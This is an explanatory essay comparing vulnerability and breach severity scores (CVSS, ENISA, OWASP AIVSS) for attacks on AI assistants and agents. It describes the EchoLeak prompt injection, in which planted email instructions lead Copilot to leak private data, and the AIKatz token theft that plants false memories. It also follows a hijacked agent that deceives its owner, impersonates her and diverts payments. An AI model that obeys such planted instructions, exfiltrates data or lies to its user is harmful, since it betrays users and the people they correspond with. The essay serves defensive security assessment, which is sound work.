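In January 2025, Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers. Copilot could read emails, stored files and Teams chats, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. An attacker could email a worker planted instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email during normal use, it could collect private data and put it in a link to the attacker's server. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

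EchoLeak scored 9.3 under version 3.1 of CVSS. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical", the highest band on the scale used by NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists the ratings behind the score.

| What CVSS rates | EchoLeak's rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet |
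| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no special conditions |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | None | The victim doesn't have to click on anything |
| Scope | Changed | The damage reaches beyond the flawed component |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker can read very sensitive data |
| Integrity | Low | The attacker can alter some data, without serious effect |
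| Availability | None | The service keeps working |

The last three ratings measure the damage. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the current specification from the US non-profit that manages CVSS, defines them in much the same way as version 3.1. Confidentiality is about who can read the data, integrity about whether the data is still trustworthy, and availability about whether people can still use the system. A small change in one rating can change the severity level. If EchoLeak had been rated as having no effect on integrity, the version 3.1 formula would have given it 8.6, which is high but not critical.

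All three ratings describe data and systems, so they don't capture a person's losses well. The 12 messages the attacker sent in Maria's name could count as a loss of integrity, because her mailbox now contains words she didn't write. But the rating would depend on how badly this affects the mail system, and would not include her friend's €300. Deleting her bank's alert would also be a loss of integrity, because availability in CVSS refers to the service, not to a particular email. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, the same deletion is a loss of availability.

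FIRST also counts it as a loss of integrity if users can deny important actions they took, for example because the system keeps poor logs. Maria has the opposite problem, because the logs show that the messages came from her account even though she didn't write them.

### The safety metric in version 4

CVSS 4.0 rates the damage to the flawed system separately from the damage to other systems connected to it. This suits agents because a flaw in an agent may do most of its damage in the user's mailbox or bank account.

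The new version also has an optional metric for human safety, which the product's supplier can set to "present" or "negligible". Its scale comes from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, and counts minor injuries as "negligible" and predictable major injuries or deaths as "present". Turning off a disabled woman's heating in winter could well count as "present". The message urging suicide in the Gemini experiment is harder to classify because the danger depends on who hears it.

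The supplier's safety rating never changes the score. An organisation that uses the product can calculate its own version of the score, which counts a threat to safety as the highest possible impact. A hospital might do this for a drug pump, but few households have anyone to do it for a boiler. NVD doesn't supply the optional ratings, so someone who looks up a flaw there will see nothing about injuries.

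Another optional metric, recovery, describes how the system recovers after an attack (Rapid7, 2023). It doesn't cover what happens to the victim, so an agent that restarts by itself would do well on it even if its owner never got her money back.

### Why the score doesn't count victims

According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score, the score suppliers normally publish, measures severity, not risk. Scorers assume a reasonable worst case, often before any attack has happened. The specification lists the number of customers affected, financial losses, threats to life and damage to reputation as factors "outside the scope of CVSS" that organisations should weigh for themselves.

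Version 4.0 lets users of a product adjust the score for what attackers are doing. The rating "attacked" applies if anyone has reported an attack, even a failed one, or if a tool exists that makes attacks easier. If nobody fills in this rating, the calculation uses the worst case, "attacked". A flaw that has harmed one person can therefore have the same score as one that has harmed a million.

EchoLeak has a critical CVSS score, although it has no known victims. The criminals who uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub didn't need a flaw in OpenClaw, because users installed the skills themselves. CVSS scores only flaws, so attacks like these get no score, however much money the victims lose.

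CVSS is still useful for its intended purpose. A company with hundreds of flaws to fix needs to know which ones a stranger could exploit from anywhere without help, and a score of 9.3 is a good indication of that. The score becomes misleading when a news report gives it without saying whether anyone used the flaw, since readers may take "critical" to describe what happened.

### ENISA's formula

ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) is closer to what a victim would want to know. Experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities wrote it with the agency to help companies decide whether to notify the authorities and the people affected. It defines severity as the estimated size of a breach's potential impact on individuals:

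severity = data type × ease of identification + circumstances of the breach

Each type of data gets a score from 1 to 4. Simple data such as names and contact details starts at 1, behavioural data such as location at 2, financial data at 3, and sensitive data such as health at 4. The assessor then adjusts for context. A list of names and phone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 3 if it comes from a pharmacy for people with diabetes, and 4 if the people on it work undercover for the police. If a breach involves several types, only the highest score counts.

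Ease of identification ranges from 0.25, when it would be extremely difficult to match the data to a person, to 1, when the data itself identifies them. The circumstances of the breach can add up to 0.5 each for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and another 0.5 if somebody caused it on purpose. The highest score is 4 × 1 + 2 = 6.

| Score | Severity | Examples of consequences |
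|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Low | Irritation, time spent re-entering information |
| 2 to below 3 | Medium | Extra costs, fear, stress |
| 3 to below 4 | High | Stolen funds, loss of a job, worsening health |
| 4 or more | Very high | Heavy debt, long-term illness, death |

ENISA scores a stolen login according to the account it opens. It gives 1 to a login for an online music shop, 3 to one for a social media account and 4 to one for online banking. An agent's access tokens would presumably be scored the same way, so the theft of ten tokens would get the score of the most sensitive account they open.

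### Maria's score

Maria's mail includes medical letters, so the data type is 4. Her name and main email address identify her directly, so ease of identification is 1. The two multiply to 4, which already puts her in the top band. The circumstances add the following:

- **Confidentiality, 0.5.** Nobody knows who the attacker is or how many people now have the letters.
- **Integrity, 0.25.** The attacker changed where a payment went, but Maria can still find the correct account number.
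- **Availability, 0.25.** The attacker deleted her bank's alert, but the bank can send it again.
- **Malicious intent, 0.5.** The attacker did all of this deliberately.

Her score is 4 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 5.5, or very high.

Suppose instead that the attacker only copies her mail. The attacker sends her friends no false messages, diverts no payments and leaves the bank's alert in her inbox, and the agent does not lie to her. Integrity and availability fall to 0, and the score is 4 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.0. This is half a point lower than when the attack included theft, impersonation and three days of deception, and it is still in the very high band.

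The bands are one point wide, so in the same circumstances the result would be similar for any type of data, even if the medical letters had not already put Maria in the top band.

| Highest data type in the mailbox | Attacker only reads | Attacker does everything | Severity in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1) | 2.0 | 2.5 | Medium |
| Behavioural (2) | 3.0 | 3.5 | High |
| Financial (3) | 4.0 | 4.5 | Very high |
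| Sensitive (4) | 5.0 | 5.5 | Very high |

A stricter assessor could give integrity and availability the full 0.5 each. A complete takeover would then score one point more than reading alone. This would move the first two rows up a band but make no difference to Maria.

The formula underrates impersonation even more when the attacker takes no data. For the man whose agent insulted his largest client, the only personal data involved might be his name and address, which score 1. Even with the maximum of 0.5 each for integrity and malice, the total is 2.0, the bottom of the medium band. He lost a client, and ENISA gives loss of employment as an example of a high-severity consequence. The formula can't rate his case as high because it starts from the data, and he was harmed by what the agent said.

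ENISA's method also gives high scores to exposures that may have harmed nobody. If an OpenClaw owner's open control panel gave access to medical letters, the exposure would score 4 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. ENISA adds the 0.5 when a badly configured website makes internal data public. The score would be the same whether a hundred strangers had read the letters or none had.

The formula doesn't include the number of people affected either, but the assessor flags the result if more than 100 people are affected. Maria's 4,000 emails could easily come from more than 100 people, so her case would probably be flagged, but her score would still be 5.5.

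The method was designed to measure the potential impact of data breaches. Because a general formula can't cover every special case, a company can state a different severity if it explains why. The method also gives the right answer for its main purpose in Maria's case, since both versions are serious enough for the company to tell her. It is much less useful for recording what the attacker did, because a regulator comparing scores of 5.0 and 5.5 couldn't tell that only one of the cases involved a theft.

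### How companies answered the AIKatz report

Companies also decide for themselves how seriously to take a report, and they can give more weight to how an attacker gets in than to what the user could lose. *AIKatz* (Kupchik, 2025) describes research at the security firm Lumia on the desktop apps for ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Malware running on the user's computer could copy the token that kept an app logged in. The attacker could then read the user's past conversations, delete new ones as they appeared, or secretly change the assistant's answers. With ChatGPT and Claude, the attacker could also plant a false memory and then restore the visible conversation, so the user probably wouldn't notice.

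According to MITRE's record of the case, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *AIKatz*, the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same three properties that CVSS rates. Yet all three companies closed the report as "informational" and did not treat it as a flaw to fix.

Microsoft's reason was that the malware runs in the same login session as the app, so the attack doesn't cross a security boundary, a line the system is supposed to defend. It offered to reconsider if Lumia could show otherwise. Anthropic's reports go through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, and the person who screened this one closed it immediately because local attacks were not of interest. OpenAI was interested at first but later concluded that most applications, including the major web browsers, might have the same weakness, with no straightforward fix, and that the cause could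 lie in the design of Windows. It suggested reporting the matter to Microsoft.

These reasons have merit. Malware running with the user's permissions can usually read the user's files and record what they type, and a chatbot app can't protect a computer that an intruder already controls. If companies paid for reports of every harmful thing such malware could do, they would have less time for flaws like EchoLeak, which a stranger can exploit by email. CVSS likewise rates a local attack as less severe than one over the internet, because fewer people can carry it out.

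But this reasoning covers only the computer, and the harm may extend beyond it. After the user removes the malware, a false memory remains in the assistant, and the attacker may be able to use the copied token from another machine until it expires. Kupchik also published code that stops other programs from reading the app's memory, which is at least a partial remedy. OpenAI pointed to Microsoft, and Microsoft saw no boundary crossed, so no company took responsibility for the problem.

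Meta fixed the flaw Patrick Wardle found in the Muse app, even though that attack also required malware on the victim's computer. But the fix was to remove one setting, which was probably much easier than changing how an app protects its memory.

Criminals steal logins of this kind. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* found that 555 of the 44,791 tokens of one common type in a collection of stolen data were probably logins for AI services. Most of the tokens would have expired within an hour, but malware can also steal the longer-lived tokens that renew them.

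OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes malware that took over Claude users' sessions in August 2026 and ran up unauthorised charges. Anthropic revoked access, removed payment methods and refunded those affected. The entry shows that people have lost money, at least temporarily, through a kind of theft that three companies had declined to rate, whereas nobody is known to have lost anything through EchoLeak. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to close the AIKatz report, because the thieves may have taken the sessions from web browsers, in which case changes to the desktop app would not have stopped them.

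### A score made for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a score for flaws in AI agents, called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

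F is the sum of ten traits, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The traits include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, long-term memory, unpredictable behaviour and the ability to change its own instructions. T depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, and M depends on how good the defences are.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant, and the assistant then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attacker gains little data and breaks nothing. The agent's traits add up to 6.5, and T is 0.97, the default. With no effective defences, M is 1, so the score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 7.1.

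| Example | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 (low) | 7.1 (high) |
| An employee poisons the data a publicity agent relies on | 5.8 (medium) | 8.9 (high) |
| A criminal uses an agent with a faked identity to extort a chief executive | 7.4 (high) | 9.3 (critical) |

This is an improvement for manipulation, which CVSS would have put near the bottom of the repair list. If most of the score comes from the agent's traits, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or removing tools, because repairing the original flaw would make little difference.

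The formula makes it harder to tell flaws apart. For an agent whose traits add up to 8, with T at 0.97 and no effective defences, CVSS scores of 2 and 9 become about 8.2 and 9.8. All ten of OWASP's examples score high or critical. Strong defences set M at 0.67, which limits the score to 6.7, or medium, however dangerous the flaw. The project describes the 0.67 value as provisional.

None of the ten traits reflects the number of victims or their losses. Maria's agent would have the same memory, tools and freedom to act whether the attacker only read her mail or also robbed her friend. AIVSS would therefore give both versions the same score if the same flaw let the attacker in. AIVSS is a better guide than CVSS to which agents could do the most damage, but it doesn't measure the damage an agent has done.

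OWASP warns users against averaging its severity scores and tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. It is also working on a decision tree that would lead an organisation through a series of questions to a course of action.

### One number or a profile

The alternative to a single score is a profile that records the types of harm, the victims, how long the harm lasted, whether it is reversible, and how certain each part is. The profiles for the two versions of Maria's case might look like this.

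| | Attacker only reads (5.0) | Attacker does everything (5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm types | Autonomy, through lost control of private information, and distress once she finds out | Also economic, relationship and perhaps reputational, with further autonomy harm from the agent's lies |
| Victims | Maria and the people who wrote to her | Also the friend who paid and the 11 other people who received false messages |
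| Duration | Three days of access, but the attacker may keep the copies for years | The same, plus the time it takes to recover money and trust |
| Reversibility | Nobody can make the letters private again | A bank may refund the €900, but the €300 is less likely to come back |
| Certainty | Copying certain, later misuse only possible | Payments also certain, damage to friendships not yet known |

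The rows clearly show how the cases differ, and each one helps in deciding how to respond. The victims row shows whom to warn, and the reversibility row shows which loss needs a quick call to the bank.

The main arguments for a number are speed and consistency. An engineer can sort 300 reports by score in a second, but sorting 300 profiles requires first deciding whether a lost friendship matters more than €900. A number also makes it possible to set a rule in advance. ENISA suggests that authorities could agree on a severity level above which companies must notify people, and hopes that a common score would make breaches in different countries easier to compare. A company could fill in a long profile and still conclude that the breach was minor, but would have more trouble explaining away a score above the threshold. Meta's engineers presumably had similar reasons for giving the Muse flaw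 a single grade, SEV-2.

A single number depends on a value judgement that many users never notice. ENISA's formula makes the type of data worth up to four points and an altered payment at most half a point, but someone who lost their savings might reasonably choose different weights. The overall impact grade in the Gemini study has a different weakness. It is the highest of four grades, so a second serious harm can't raise it.

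The people who design scores seem aware of the problem. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to also publish the ratings behind it, so readers can see that EchoLeak's 9.3 came mostly from how easily an attacker could read data. The EDPB asks companies to weigh several criteria and points out that losing someone's medical details may have different consequences from disclosing them to a stranger.

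Certainty is particularly hard to combine with severity in a single score. One common method multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a certain loss of €50 scores the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €50,000. But someone who has lost €50 needs a refund, while someone who might lose €50,000 needs a warning. Because so many agent cases consist of things an attacker could have done, a record that merges certainty and severity will overstate or understate the harm in most of them.

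A numerical score makes more sense than a profile for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, because there are no victims to describe and the main decision is what to repair first. After a takeover, a profile of the harm is the better record. An authority that needs a threshold can still calculate a score from the profile, but a reader can't tell from a score of 5.5 who was harmed or what they lost.

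Profiles take more work to produce, and some of the entries will be guesses. A company may not know how many friends stopped trusting Maria, and asking them would reveal more about her private life. It may also prefer to mark a harm as "uncertain" rather than investigate it. Each entry on certainty should cite its evidence, such as a bank statement or a log, and "unknown" should be a separate answer from "none".
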